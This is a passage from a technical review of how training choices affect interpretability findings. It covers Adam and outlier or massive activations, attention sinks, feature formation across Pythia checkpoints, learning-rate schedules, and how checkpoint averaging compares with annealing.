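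Neither experiment would show whether a model uses a frequency signal. Causality scores don't show this either. They test whether the model uses the map from subject to object, and that map can exist because of frequency without carrying any information about it. To test whether the model uses a frequency signal, a researcher would find a direction that predicts how common a word or fact was in the training data, change the activation along it, and see whether the model's answers or confidence changed. The closest existing evidence comes from Voita and colleagues' translation models, in which the rare-word head contributed heavily to the output. The test has not yet been done for facts.

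## The optimizer's effect on coordinates and very large activations

Word frequency distorts embeddings partly because Adam enlarges the updates of rare tokens. Adam may also cause a pattern found in most large language models, where a few coordinates of the residual stream (single entries in its vector of $d$ numbers) are far larger than the rest, and they are the same few for almost any input. In the standard version of Pythia-410m, one of them is coordinate 357. A coordinate can stand out because of how the optimizer updates the weights, so coordinate 357 may not represent anything.

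### Why no coordinate should stand out

Transformer theory gives no reason to expect special coordinates. Each layer reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it through another matrix. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that one could therefore rotate the whole stream without changing what the model computes. Let $R$ be a rotation, so that $R^\top R = I$. Replace the activation $h$ with $Rh$, each reading matrix $W$ with $WR^\top$, and each writing matrix $V$ with $RV$. Every layer then receives the same input as before:

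$$(WR^\top)(Rh) = Wh$$

The outputs don't change, although nearly every number in the residual stream does. The loss can't favour one set of axes over another, so a feature should point in an arbitrary direction, with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length along each axis. In a model with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of length 100 would add about 2.8 to each. (Neurons inside an MLP are different. A nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so their axes do have a special role.)

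Elhage and colleagues, all at Anthropic, found something else in a model with 200 million weights. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value, far out in the tail. To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{mean}_j\,(h_j - \mu)^4}{\left(\text{mean}_j\,(h_j - \mu)^2\right)^2}$$

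Here $\mu$ is the average entry. If features point in random directions, the entries should roughly follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the same activations. So the large values lined up with the coordinate axes. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

### How Adam depends on the axes

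In Adam's full update rule, which *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) sets out, each weight has a running average $m$ of its gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of $g^2$:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Both start at zero, so Adam corrects them for the early steps, with $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat v_t = v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$, and then updates the weight:

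$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The squaring and the division apply to each weight separately, so the update depends on the choice of coordinate axes.

Suppose there are two weights and the first gradient is (3, 4). After bias correction, $\hat m = (3, 4)$ and $\sqrt{\hat v} = (3, 4)$, so Adam moves the weights in the direction $-(1, 1)$. Now rotate the axes so that the first points along the gradient, which becomes (5, 0). Adam then moves in the direction $-(1, 0)$, which is $-(0.6, 0.8)$ in the original coordinates. The two steps differ even though the loss and the starting point are the same. Plain gradient descent would move in the direction $-(0.6, 0.8)$ whichever axes it used.

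The two Adam steps are about 8 degrees apart, but the angle can be much larger when there are more weights. If one entry of the gradient is 100 and the other 99 are 1, Adam's first step is about 79 degrees from the plain gradient descent step.

Over many steps, the size of Adam's updates depends more on how consistent a weight's gradient is than on how large it is. A weight whose gradient is 0.0001 at every step gets full-sized updates. With the usual setting of $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a weight whose gradient alternates between +1 and −1 gets updates about a twentieth as large. A small but consistent gradient can therefore make a few coordinates grow a lot.

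### Testing whether Adam is the cause

None of this shows that Adam produces the large coordinates. Elhage and colleagues investigated by ruling out other causes. LayerNorm, the usual rescaling step before each layer, learns a separate scale for each coordinate, so it treats coordinates slightly differently. They replaced it with a version that has a single scale for all coordinates, and the outliers remained. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic could also favour some axes, but rotating the finished model's weights barely changed its loss.

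In their most informative experiment, Elhage and colleagues inserted a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, and trained the model from scratch. This separates the stream's axes from the axes in which the weights are stored, which Adam uses. The outliers appeared along the weights' axes. Kurtosis was almost exactly 3 in the residual stream, but high when the activations were rotated into the layers' own axes. In a second model, with a different rotation for each layer, the outliers nearly disappeared. Both models trained as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam only provisionally, because some other effect of training could have explained the results.

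A more direct test is to change only the optimizer. A model with 12 million weights, trained with Adam on simple children's stories, reached an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) above 100. The same model stayed near 0 throughout training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum, which averages recent gradients without rescaling each weight's update. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The outliers disappeared at equal loss, so the comparison meets the counterfactual test for an artifact fairly well, at least in a tiny model.

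In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on a GPT-2 model with 130 million weights. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70.5 with RMSProp (which rescales each weight's update but doesn't average the gradient), and 5.0 with SGD and momentum. They also built a version of Adam that rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes the step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. Kurtosis fell to 3.0, while perplexity barely changed (26.8 against 26.6).

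Rotating the optimizer's axes can coincide with better performance. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) used SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in rotated axes that it adapts during training. In a model with 125 million weights, switching from Adam to SOAP cut kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. Their kurtosis measure equals 1 when all coordinates are equally large, so it isn't directly comparable with the other kurtosis figures here. Smaller learning rates also reduced outliers, as did a larger $\epsilon$, which weakens Adam's rescaling.

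### Why Adam isn't the whole explanation

The results from Kaul and colleagues depended on a second change. In an ordinary attention head, the weights on earlier tokens have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still put its attention somewhere. It often goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Kaul and colleagues let heads attend to almost nothing by adding 1 to the denominator of the usual formula:

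$$a_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

They trained the 130-million-weight model with each combination of attention and optimizer, this time for longer:

| Attention | Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 22.9 | 515 | 142 |
| Changed | Adam | 22.7 | 175 | 144 |
| Ordinary | Rotated Adam | 23.1 | 446 | 20 |
| Changed | Rotated Adam | 22.8 | 10 | 7 |

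Rotating Adam removed most of the outliers at ordinary tokens, but those at the first token hardly shrank unless the attention formula changed too. In a model built like Llama 2, rotating Adam alone made almost no difference at any position. Kurtosis rose again, to 188, when the experimenters made both changes but restored ordinary LayerNorm. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Adam alone makes outliers line up with coordinates. Elhage and colleagues' rotated models lost this alignment even with ordinary attention, and it isn't clear why the results differ.

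He and colleagues also found a large role for normalisation. They removed the normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable. In a model with 7 billion weights, average kurtosis then peaked at under 10, compared with over 600 for the standard design, at about the same loss. Elhage and colleagues had shown only that normalisation doesn't cause outliers by treating coordinates differently. It could still allow large activations, because a layer that receives a rescaled input is hardly affected by the size of the original. He and colleagues suggest that extreme outliers come from normalisation and Adam acting together, with the architecture allowing activations to become very large and Adam tending to place them on a few axes.

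### Identical models that drift apart

The clearest evidence that Adam's dependence on axes changes what a model learns comes from a different set of coordinates, those inside an attention head. A head scores pairs of tokens using two matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and the scores depend only on the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. Rotating both matrices by $A$ leaves the product unchanged:

$$(AW_Q)^\top(AW_K) = W_Q^\top W_K$$

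Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, used this to create pairs of two-layer transformers that initially computed the same function. The two models in each pair learned addition modulo 47 from the same data in the same order. To measure how far rounding errors alone would drive two copies apart, Singh also trained control pairs without a rotation, in which one copy's weights had a random disturbance of about one part in ten million.

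With Adam, the outputs of the rotated pairs differed at the first step by about 10,000 times as much as those of the control pairs. By the end of training, the difference between their $W_Q^\top W_K$ products was 56% of the size of the product. With SGD, rotated pairs differed no more than the controls. The same was true of a version of Adam that shares one scale across all weights, so the cause is Adam's separate scaling of each weight, not adaptive step sizes in general.

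Singh repeated the experiment with LoRA adapters, and Adam again separated the paired copies at the first step. The copies performed about equally well, with final losses on unseen text that differed by 0.0008 nats. A researcher comparing them might attribute their differences to different strategies or data, when only an arbitrary choice of axes had varied.

The models were small, and Singh removed some common components to make the symmetry exact. The experiment also doesn't explain the large coordinates in the residual stream, because an optimizer can depend on axes without producing outliers along them.

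### What the largest activations do

Removing the most extreme outliers, called massive activations, from a finished model harms it, which suggests that they are not only a side effect of Adam. There are usually fewer than ten of them, and they mostly occur at the first token or at punctuation. They can be over a thousand times larger than the median activation.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the six largest activations in Pythia-160M to zero reduced accuracy from 41% to 21%. Accuracy was 40.6% when six others, chosen at random, were zeroed instead. The weights that produce these activations matter just as much. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that zeroing a tiny set of such weights makes a model repeat the user's prompt instead of answering. In Llama-3-8B, the set makes up 0.0005%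 of all weights.

One function of massive activations is to support attention sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how this works in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers write huge values into a few coordinates at the first token. The values stay in the residual stream until layers near the end cancel them by writing similar values with the opposite sign. In between, each layer rescales the activation before reading it:

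$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

Two invented activations with four coordinates, (1000, 2, −1, 3) and (1000, −3, 4, 1), become roughly (2, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006) and (2, −0.006, 0.008, 0.002) after rescaling. The large coordinate makes the others so small that the two vectors are nearly identical. Later layers therefore receive nearly the same vector at the first token every time, and attention heads can learn to direct spare attention there. Which token comes first hardly matters, because over 98% of the tokens in each model's vocabulary produced massive activations in that position when Sun and colleagues tested them.

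An intervention on Llama-3-8B supports this account. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the first layer's MLP output at the first token, and neither the massive activations nor the attention sinks formed.

A massive activation can be important without representing any property of the input. Fahradyan and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who found that zeroing massive activations did serious damage but replacing them with their average over many inputs made almost no difference. The model depends on these activations as it would on a built-in constant, and their small variations have little effect. A researcher who ablated coordinate 357 only by zeroing it might mistake it for a vital feature.

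*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing sinks completely made models worse, but weakening them moderately made models better. Researchers have proposed other functions for massive activations, such as making the model's outputs more stable. When Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the four largest activations in a small GPT model, the share of predictions that stayed the same under small, deliberately harmful changes to the input fell from 59% to 2%.

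### Separating location, size and function

The evidence that outliers come from the optimizer and the evidence that models need them mostly address different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The questions are why an activation is at a particular coordinate, why it is as large as it is, and what it does.

Which coordinates carry the very large activations is largely an accident of training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different seeds. The three coordinates with the largest activations at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in the standard version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the run they followed closely, the final three had become the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so. They were also the same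 for ten unrelated passages of text. This consistency might make a coordinate look like a deliberate part of the design, and repeating the analysis on more text would only strengthen that impression.

Size depends heavily on training settings. Sun and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then retrained it with one design choice changed at a time:

| Training setup | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
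|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Without weight decay, the largest activation more than tripled, but the sink ratio, which measures how common attention sinks are, fell and the model performed slightly worse. An activation's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance, at least once it is large enough to dominate the rescaling.

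McClendon and colleagues explain the size as a balance between growth from Adam's updates and shrinkage from weight decay. In a model with 51 million weights, the peak size was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength, so cutting the decay to a quarter would double the peak. They also found that, for the weights that produce large coordinates in Pythia, the gradient's push to keep the weights large was only about a hundredth as strong as the decay, but Adam's rescaling made it stronger than the decay. This fits the idea that Adam amplifies weak, steady gradients.

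In *S²D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) claim more broadly that outliers are an artifact of long training with AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay. They found larger outliers in SigLIP2, an extensively trained vision model, than in its predecessors SigLIP and CLIP. But the three models differ in other ways besides training length, and in experiments by Sun and colleagues, doubling the training data reduced the largest activation to 1,848.

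In a trained network, several coordinates often share a function. When McClendon and colleagues ablated the three leading coordinates in Pythia-410m one at a time, partway through training, the share of attention going to the sink fell by at most 0.015. It fell by 0.08 when they ablated all three together, so testing coordinates individually would have missed most of the effect.

One network can use massive activations to perform a function that another performs without them. The last two models in the table had far smaller activations than the standard one, but sinks were about as common or more so, and the models predicted text slightly better. McClendon and colleagues also cite work by Park and colleagues, who trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens using a different optimizer and did not get the usual outliers. Massive activations are therefore an artifact in the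 sense that the task doesn't require them. Deleting them from an ordinary model can still ruin it, whereas image classifiers stop needing their class-selective neurons.

Large weights are not necessarily important. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that a few weights are critical in two OLMo models, but in other tests, zeroing weights chosen only for being the largest had no effect.

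There is less evidence about the milder outliers that occur at every token, which rotating Adam removed most clearly in GPT-2. Kaul and colleagues suspect that these coordinates don't correspond to any meaningful feature, because the same coordinates are outliers for every input. But their values could still vary with the input and carry information. A researcher could test this by replacing the values with their averages, as Mingjie Sun and colleagues did for massive activations.

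### Reading features from the optimizer's steps

Adam can also mislead researchers who study training itself. To detect a feature forming, they may collect the optimizer's recent steps and find the main directions in which the weights are moving. *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) compares this method with using the gradients directly, in small transformers learning modular arithmetic. Xu nudged the weights along each direction and measured how much this changed the way the model's answer depended on its input, relative to a nudge in a random direction.

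Directions from AdamW's steps had at most about 9 times the effect of random directions for addition, and 3 to 4 times for three other operations. Directions from the gradients had peak effects 100 to 330 times those of random directions. When one model learned all four operations together, directions from AdamW's steps had less effect than random ones, while directions from gradients computed separately for each operation had 20 to 45 times the effect of random ones.

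Xu acknowledges that the result for single operations is close to a tautology, because the gradient and the measured effect come from the same derivatives. The result for four operations is more interesting, but the gradients both avoid Adam's rescaling and keep the operations separate, so the comparison can't show how much of the failure is due to Adam.

The directions from the gradients weren't necessary for learning either. When Xu removed them from the gradients of the attention weights, the model learned addition about as quickly as before. Restricting those gradients to three of the directions made learning 2.2 times faster, but restricting them to three random directions made it 2.4 times faster.

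## Learning-rate schedules and checkpoint averaging

Researchers have retrained networks with a different data order or optimizer and compared the results. Few have done this for learning-rate schedules or checkpoint averaging, so there is less direct evidence about their effects. Most claims about how either practice affects features are inferred from when structures appear during training and from how closely an averaged model resembles an annealed one, which is trained until its learning rate has decayed to near zero.

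### When a gradual change looks sudden

Training plots usually show the step number on the horizontal axis, but the size of a step varies with the learning rate. Suppose a feature grows by one unit per step at the peak learning rate, and proportionally less at lower rates. If warmup is linear and lasts 1,000 steps, the feature grows by 125 units in the first 500 steps, 375 in the next 500, and 500 in every 500 after that. On the plot, the feature grows slowly at first and then faster, but only because the step size has increased.

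Learning-rate decay can also cause a sudden improvement. At a high learning rate, the weights keep overshooting good values. Lowering the rate lets them settle, so the loss often falls quickly near the end of training. An ability that seems to emerge at that point may have been present earlier but hidden by noise in the weights.

Widely spaced checkpoints make this worse. If a feature takes 5,000 steps to form and the nearest checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 10,000, it will be missing from one and complete in the other. Chen and colleagues had this problem when they looked for their grammar transition in the five MultiBERTs with intermediate checkpoints. Attention to grammatical partners had already jumped and levelled off by step 20,000, but the checkpoints were too far apart to show when it jumped.

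Their own training runs allowed a better check. Warmup ended at step 10,000 and the learning rate then fell steadily, so no abrupt change in the schedule coincided with the steep drop in loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Something else could still have lengthened the steps. Chen and colleagues therefore replotted the transition against three other measures of progress, where $w_t$ is the vector of weights at step $t$:

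$$\|w_t\| \qquad\quad \|w_t - w_0\| \qquad\quad \sum_{i=1}^{t}\|w_i - w_{i-1}\|$$

The transition stayed abrupt when measured against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point, and the length of the path they had travelled. The calculation of path length joins saved checkpoints with straight lines, so it underestimates the true length.

This makes it unlikely that larger steps squeezed a gradual change into a short stretch of training, but it doesn't show that the transition would happen under every schedule. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that poor training settings may cause abrupt transitions, and that theirs might vanish with a different architecture and optimizer. Testing this would require retraining the model with other settings, not just replotting an existing run.

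### Early transitions in Pythia

The same question applies to reports that Pythia models settle much of their structure very early. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They treated features at neighbouring checkpoints as the same if their activity on a fixed text sample had a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted a feature as newly born if it had no match at the previous checkpoint.

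Feature births per step fell about 40-fold after the first 1,000 steps (0.7% of training). A small group of features lasted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 of these persistent features, and 37 were already present at step 1,000, when the model was still poor at predicting text.

Warmup probably doesn't explain the fast start, because it makes early steps smaller. If the learning rate rose linearly over the first 1% of training, a common setting, the rates for the first 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000 steps would add up to 35% of the total for 1,000 steps at the peak rate. Features would then have turned over even faster relative to the learning rate than the step count suggests.

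The checkpoint spacing matters more. In Pythia-410M, Stecher and colleagues counted 1.41 million birth events in the first interval and 0.29 million in the second. They count one event for each token on which a new feature is active, so features active on more tokens count for more. The second interval was nine times as long, so the roughly fivefold drop in events became a 44-fold drop in the rate. But a feature can be born only once per interval, however long the interval is. If the model had replaced every feature in both intervals, the measured rate would still have fallen about ninefold.

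The slowdown is probably real, since the longer interval had fewer births. Its size and timing are much less certain. The first interval compares a random network with a partly trained one, so it was bound to contain many births, and the data don't show whether they happened at step 100 or step 900.

The persistent features did matter to the finished models, at least as a group. Stecher and colleagues replaced all of them with their average values at once and measured the rise in loss. They did the same for features that were about as broad in the final model but had been stable at fewer checkpoints, and for narrow features, which they matched to the persistent ones by how often they fired:

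| Features removed | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Broad but less persistent | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow | −0.01 | 0.24 |

This supports Saphra's view that a feature's history contains information that the final checkpoint lacks, although the uncertainty ranges for the first two groups overlap in the smaller model. But in Pythia-160M, 32 of the 51 features had fairly clear labels, such as words that open a sentence ("Although", "However"), and removing all 32 together raised the loss by only 0.001. Removing the other 19, which mostly responded to encoding errors and fragments of characters, raised it by 0.91. A researcher who assumed that the model relied on a persistent, readable feature would probably have been wrong.

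A later event in the same model is harder to interpret. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in layer 11 fell from 612 to 39, while the model's overall loss kept improving. The activations had concentrated in far fewer directions, and the SAE could no longer represent them well. By the end, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with their average, so some of the apparent feature deaths may be failures of the SAE. The checkpoints are also 40,000 steps apart, so the collapse could have taken ten steps or all 40,000.

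*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two numbers, rather than SAEs, to describe activations. One measures how far a document's average activation lies from that of other documents, relative to the spread within the document. The other is the effective number of directions along which the document's tokens vary. In eight trained models, both numbers settled into a small region as the text passed through the layers, whereas in untrained networks they mostly drifted away from it. Song and colleagues describe the training of Pythia-1.4B as a phase transition between these two patterns, driven by the training step.

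Plotting an early transition like this against step count can exaggerate it. Suppose a researcher has checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, both during a linear warmup. The learning rate summed over steps grows with the square of the step number, so three quarters of the sum at step 512 comes after step 256. A change that is steady relative to this sum would therefore appear to happen mostly between the two checkpoints. Plotting the change against the distance the weights have travelled, as Chen and colleagues did, would help separate a real transition from this effect.

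### How the final learning rate affects geometry

Schedules may also change what a finished model looks like. The 108 OLMo-style models that Kulkarni and colleagues trained provide some of the few controlled comparisons. These models have 4 to 75 million weights, not counting embeddings. The effective rank of a model's output embeddings depends on the matrix's singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how far the embeddings extend along each of their main directions:

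$$R = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right) \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

If two directions are equally large, the effective rank is 2. If one has 90% of the total and the other 10%, it is about 1.4. Kulkarni and colleagues divide the result by its largest possible value to compare models of different widths.

They varied one setting at a time and measured its effect on both the effective rank and the loss:

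| Change in training | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises, mostly in smaller models | Falls, then rises again |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Worse in the smallest models, often better in larger ones |
| Higher peak learning rate | Changes little | Better in smaller models, worse in larger ones |
| Higher final learning rate | Somewhat higher if the rate stops at 10% of its peak | Worse |

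Decaying the learning rate to zero or to 1% of its peak made little difference to the effective rank. Stopping the decay at 10% kept the effective rank higher, but the size of this effect is unclear because the paper describes it as consistent in the text and the changes as minimal in a figure caption. The models whose learning rate decayed least had the most evenly spread embeddings and the worst loss, so a researcher who took an even spread as a sign of better representations would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

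Among models with 28 million weights and a loss near 5, the effective rank varied from about 40% to 80% of its maximum. This difference looks like a training artifact, but it was sometimes harmful. Some of the smallest models performed well despite a very low effective rank, then became much worse when the researchers reduced the precision of their weights.

This variation was mostly confined to the output embeddings. The effective rank of the final layer's activations varied much less across training settings, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who probes activations. But effective rank is a coarse measure, because two models can spread their activations over the same number of directions but use them for different features.

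The learning-rate schedule doesn't explain every late change in geometry either. In Pythia-14M, the effective rank dropped sharply near the end of training as the loss got worse. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo-style model with the same configuration, except that its attention and MLP parts ran sequentially instead of in parallel. This model showed neither problem, so the schedule can't have been the only cause.

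### Why averaging resembles decay

Some developers skip the decay phase and average checkpoints instead. To see why this can work, consider four checkpoints $\theta_0$ to $\theta_3$ from a run with a constant learning rate, and let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be the changes in the weights between them. The first change is part of three checkpoints, the second of two, and the third only of the last. The average is therefore

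$$\frac{\theta_0+\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3}{4} = \theta_0 + \tfrac34 d_1 + \tfrac12 d_2 + \tfrac14 d_3$$

Later changes count for less, as they would if the learning rate had been falling. For unequal weights $c_j$ that sum to 1, *WSM* derives the general rule that change $i$ counts in proportion to the weights of all the checkpoints that contain it:

$$w_i = \sum_{j=i}^{k} c_j$$

A developer can also use the rule in reverse to imitate a given decay curve. Each checkpoint between the first and the last gets the weight $c_j = w_j - w_{j+1}$, the last gets $w_k$, and the first gets whatever remains. The imitation is coarse because all the steps between two checkpoints get the same weight. In the main experiment in *WSM*, the checkpoints were 25 billion tokens apart.

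The formula is exact for the changes that the original run made. A run with real decay would have made different changes, because smaller steps lead to different weights and therefore different gradients. For example, a single weight that starts at 1, with loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and a learning rate of 0.5, has checkpoints 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which average 0.469. If the experimenter retrains from 1 with the learning rate multiplied by 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in turn, the weight becomes 0.625, then 0.469, and finally 0.410.

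The decayed run gets closer to the minimum at 0. Its early steps are smaller, so it stays longer in the region with steep gradients, and its later gradients are larger than the recorded ones.

Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *QAM*, correct for this by changing the weights on the checkpoints. They multiply together one factor for each change,

$$\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac34 t\right)\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12 t\right)\left(\tfrac34+\tfrac14 t\right)$$

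and use the coefficients of the resulting polynomial, which are 3/32, 13/32, 13/32 and 3/32. In the example this weighted average is 0.410, the same as the decayed run. Wang and colleagues prove that the match is exact for every quadratic loss under plain gradient descent.

They also prove that no method can do this for losses in general. Their proof constructs two loss functions for which training produces the same checkpoints, with the same gradients and loss values at each one, but a run with a decayed learning rate would end at different weights for each loss. The saved checkpoints therefore can't fully determine the annealed model. The error is small when the steps are small, but real checkpoints are separated by thousands of Adam steps, to which the proof doesn't directly apply.

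Averaged and annealed models often perform similarly, but they are not interchangeable. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) compared them on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and image classification. Averages taken during a long run performed about as well as runs with a shorter decay. But replacing decay entirely with averaging gave worse final results on all but one task, where results varied a lot between runs. Once the learning rate had decayed to zero, averaging a run's checkpoints added little.

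*WSM* reports the opposite for a language model with 16.3 billion parameters. The developers trained the model on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then trained two continuations on 400 billion tokens of higher-quality data. The best averaged model scored 63.95 across a set of benchmarks, and the best decayed model 62.67. The two studies used different models, tasks and decay schedules, so it isn't clear why they disagree.

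Two averages of the same checkpoints can behave very differently. Wang and colleagues averaged 40 checkpoints from a 9-billion-parameter model twice, once with their own coefficients and once with those from *WSM*. Their average scored more than 32 points higher on mathematics, partly because the *WSM* average often failed to generate proper answers. With shorter windows, the differences were mostly small, and some favored *WSM*. A researcher who studies an averaged model therefore needs to know which checkpoints were averaged and with what coefficients.

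### What averaging could do to features

When researchers average two networks that they trained separately, the result often has much weaker activations than either one. This is variance collapse. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and call its value $a$ in one network and $b$ in the other. Averaging the weights gives $(a+b)/2$. If both values have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, then

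$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right) = \frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

If the two units are unrelated, $\rho$ is 0 and the variance halves. This can happen even when both networks have learned the same features, because unit 12 in one may represent the same feature as unit 40 in the other. The next layer then receives weaker inputs and averages its own mismatched weights, so the variance can shrink further with depth. Normalisation layers can restore the overall size of the activations, but they can't recover signals that have cancelled out.

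Checkpoints from the same run may avoid this problem because they share a starting point, and unit 12 usually has the same function from one checkpoint to the next. If each pair had a correlation of 0.98, an average of four checkpoints would keep 98.5% of the variance. Many same-run averages perform well, which suggests that any collapse is far from complete.

A partial version could still affect some features more than others. Suppose one feature has the same direction in all four checkpoints, while another appears at full strength in only two. If we treat the layer as linear and hold its inputs fixed, averaging would leave the first feature unchanged and halve the strength of the second. The second would then explain a quarter as much variance as before, so PCA and SAEs would be less likely to find it. Lampinen and colleagues found that a feature's size is a poor guide to its role, so this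 drop in size needn't mean the feature had become less important.

Whether that counts as an artifact depends on what the second feature was. If it was noise from a high learning rate, averaging would have removed it from the model. If it was a real feature the model was still learning, averaging would have understated it.

There is some indirect evidence that features move while keeping their function. Stecher and colleagues found that persistent features responded to much the same tokens from step 1,000 onwards, but the features' directions kept changing for most of training. Replacing these directions in the final Pythia-160M with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features. However, that comparison spans nearly the whole run, while developers usually average checkpoints from a much shorter stretch near the end. The directions also came from separately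 trained SAEs, which could account for some of the movement.

To follow a feature from several checkpoints into their average, researchers would need a tool that identifies the same feature in each model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares ways of doing this across 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M. An SAE trained on the final checkpoint failed on early ones. Separate SAEs could reconstruct each checkpoint, but they needed far more active features, and their feature indices did not match across checkpoints. A single dictionary trained on all the checkpoints gave each feature the same index throughout, but it needed many more parameters. Such a dictionary could also be trained on an averaged model, treated as one more checkpoint.

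### Interpretability before and after annealing

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) compares interpretability before and after the learning rate decays. Its models make each prediction from 33,732 labelled concepts, concepts learned without labels, and a remainder that covers whatever the two sets of concepts miss. The learning rate stayed constant for the first 80% of training, then decayed to zero over the last 20%.

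Madsen and colleagues scored the models before and after this last phase on four measures:

| Measure | Change after annealing |
|---|---|
| How accurately the model predicts which concepts a text contains | Very small |
| How much of the prediction goes through concepts | Very small |
| How well each labelled concept's direction matches its label | Almost none |
| Statistical dependence between the labelled and unlabelled parts | Falls by a factor of 3 to 10 |

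Madsen and colleagues report that their models' representations become more disentangled with scale, meaning that the labelled and unlabelled parts overlap less. Training compute explained only 14% of the variation in this measure before annealing, but about 80% afterwards. A researcher with only the pre-annealing checkpoints would have had little reason to report a trend.

Other things changed while the learning rate fell. Earlier in training, the program had replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct ones half the time (teacher forcing). During annealing, it reduced this share to zero and began to limit the unlabelled part to its 128 strongest concepts. Madsen and colleagues attribute the fall in dependence to changes like these. The annealed models had also seen more text, so the comparison can't show how much the learning rate contributed.

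A separate experiment by Madsen and colleagues shows that this confound is serious. They held the learning rate constant and reduced teacher forcing early in training, to 50% for one model and to zero for another. The two models performed about equally well on language tasks. But when another language model rated how well their concept directions matched the labels on a scale from 1 to 5, the 50% model reached about 3.7 and the zero model stayed near 2.6. So a training schedule can change an interpretability score without much change in measured ability, although this experiment varied the teacher-forcing schedule, not the learning-rate schedule.

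The match between directions and labels is the most useful of the four measures for judging the effect of the learning rate itself. Madsen and colleagues compute it from the stored concept directions and the output embeddings, so switching off teacher forcing can't change the score directly. The score hardly changed during annealing, which suggests that decay left these directions mostly intact. Unlike features in an ordinary language model, these directions are tied to fixed labels by the training objective, so they may be unusually stable.

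### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Nobody seems to have compared the features of one ordinary language model in raw, annealed and averaged form. Existing models aren't ideal for this because developers often switch to better data when they start to lower the learning rate, so a difference between a stable checkpoint and the final model could come from the data.

A researcher could avoid this by forking a run into two branches from a checkpoint late in its constant phase and training both on the same batches in the same order. One branch would keep the learning rate constant, and the other would lower it to zero. The constant branch's last checkpoint would serve as the raw model, and the average of its checkpoints as the averaged model. Repeating the annealed branch with the batches shuffled would show how much findings vary between runs with the same schedule.

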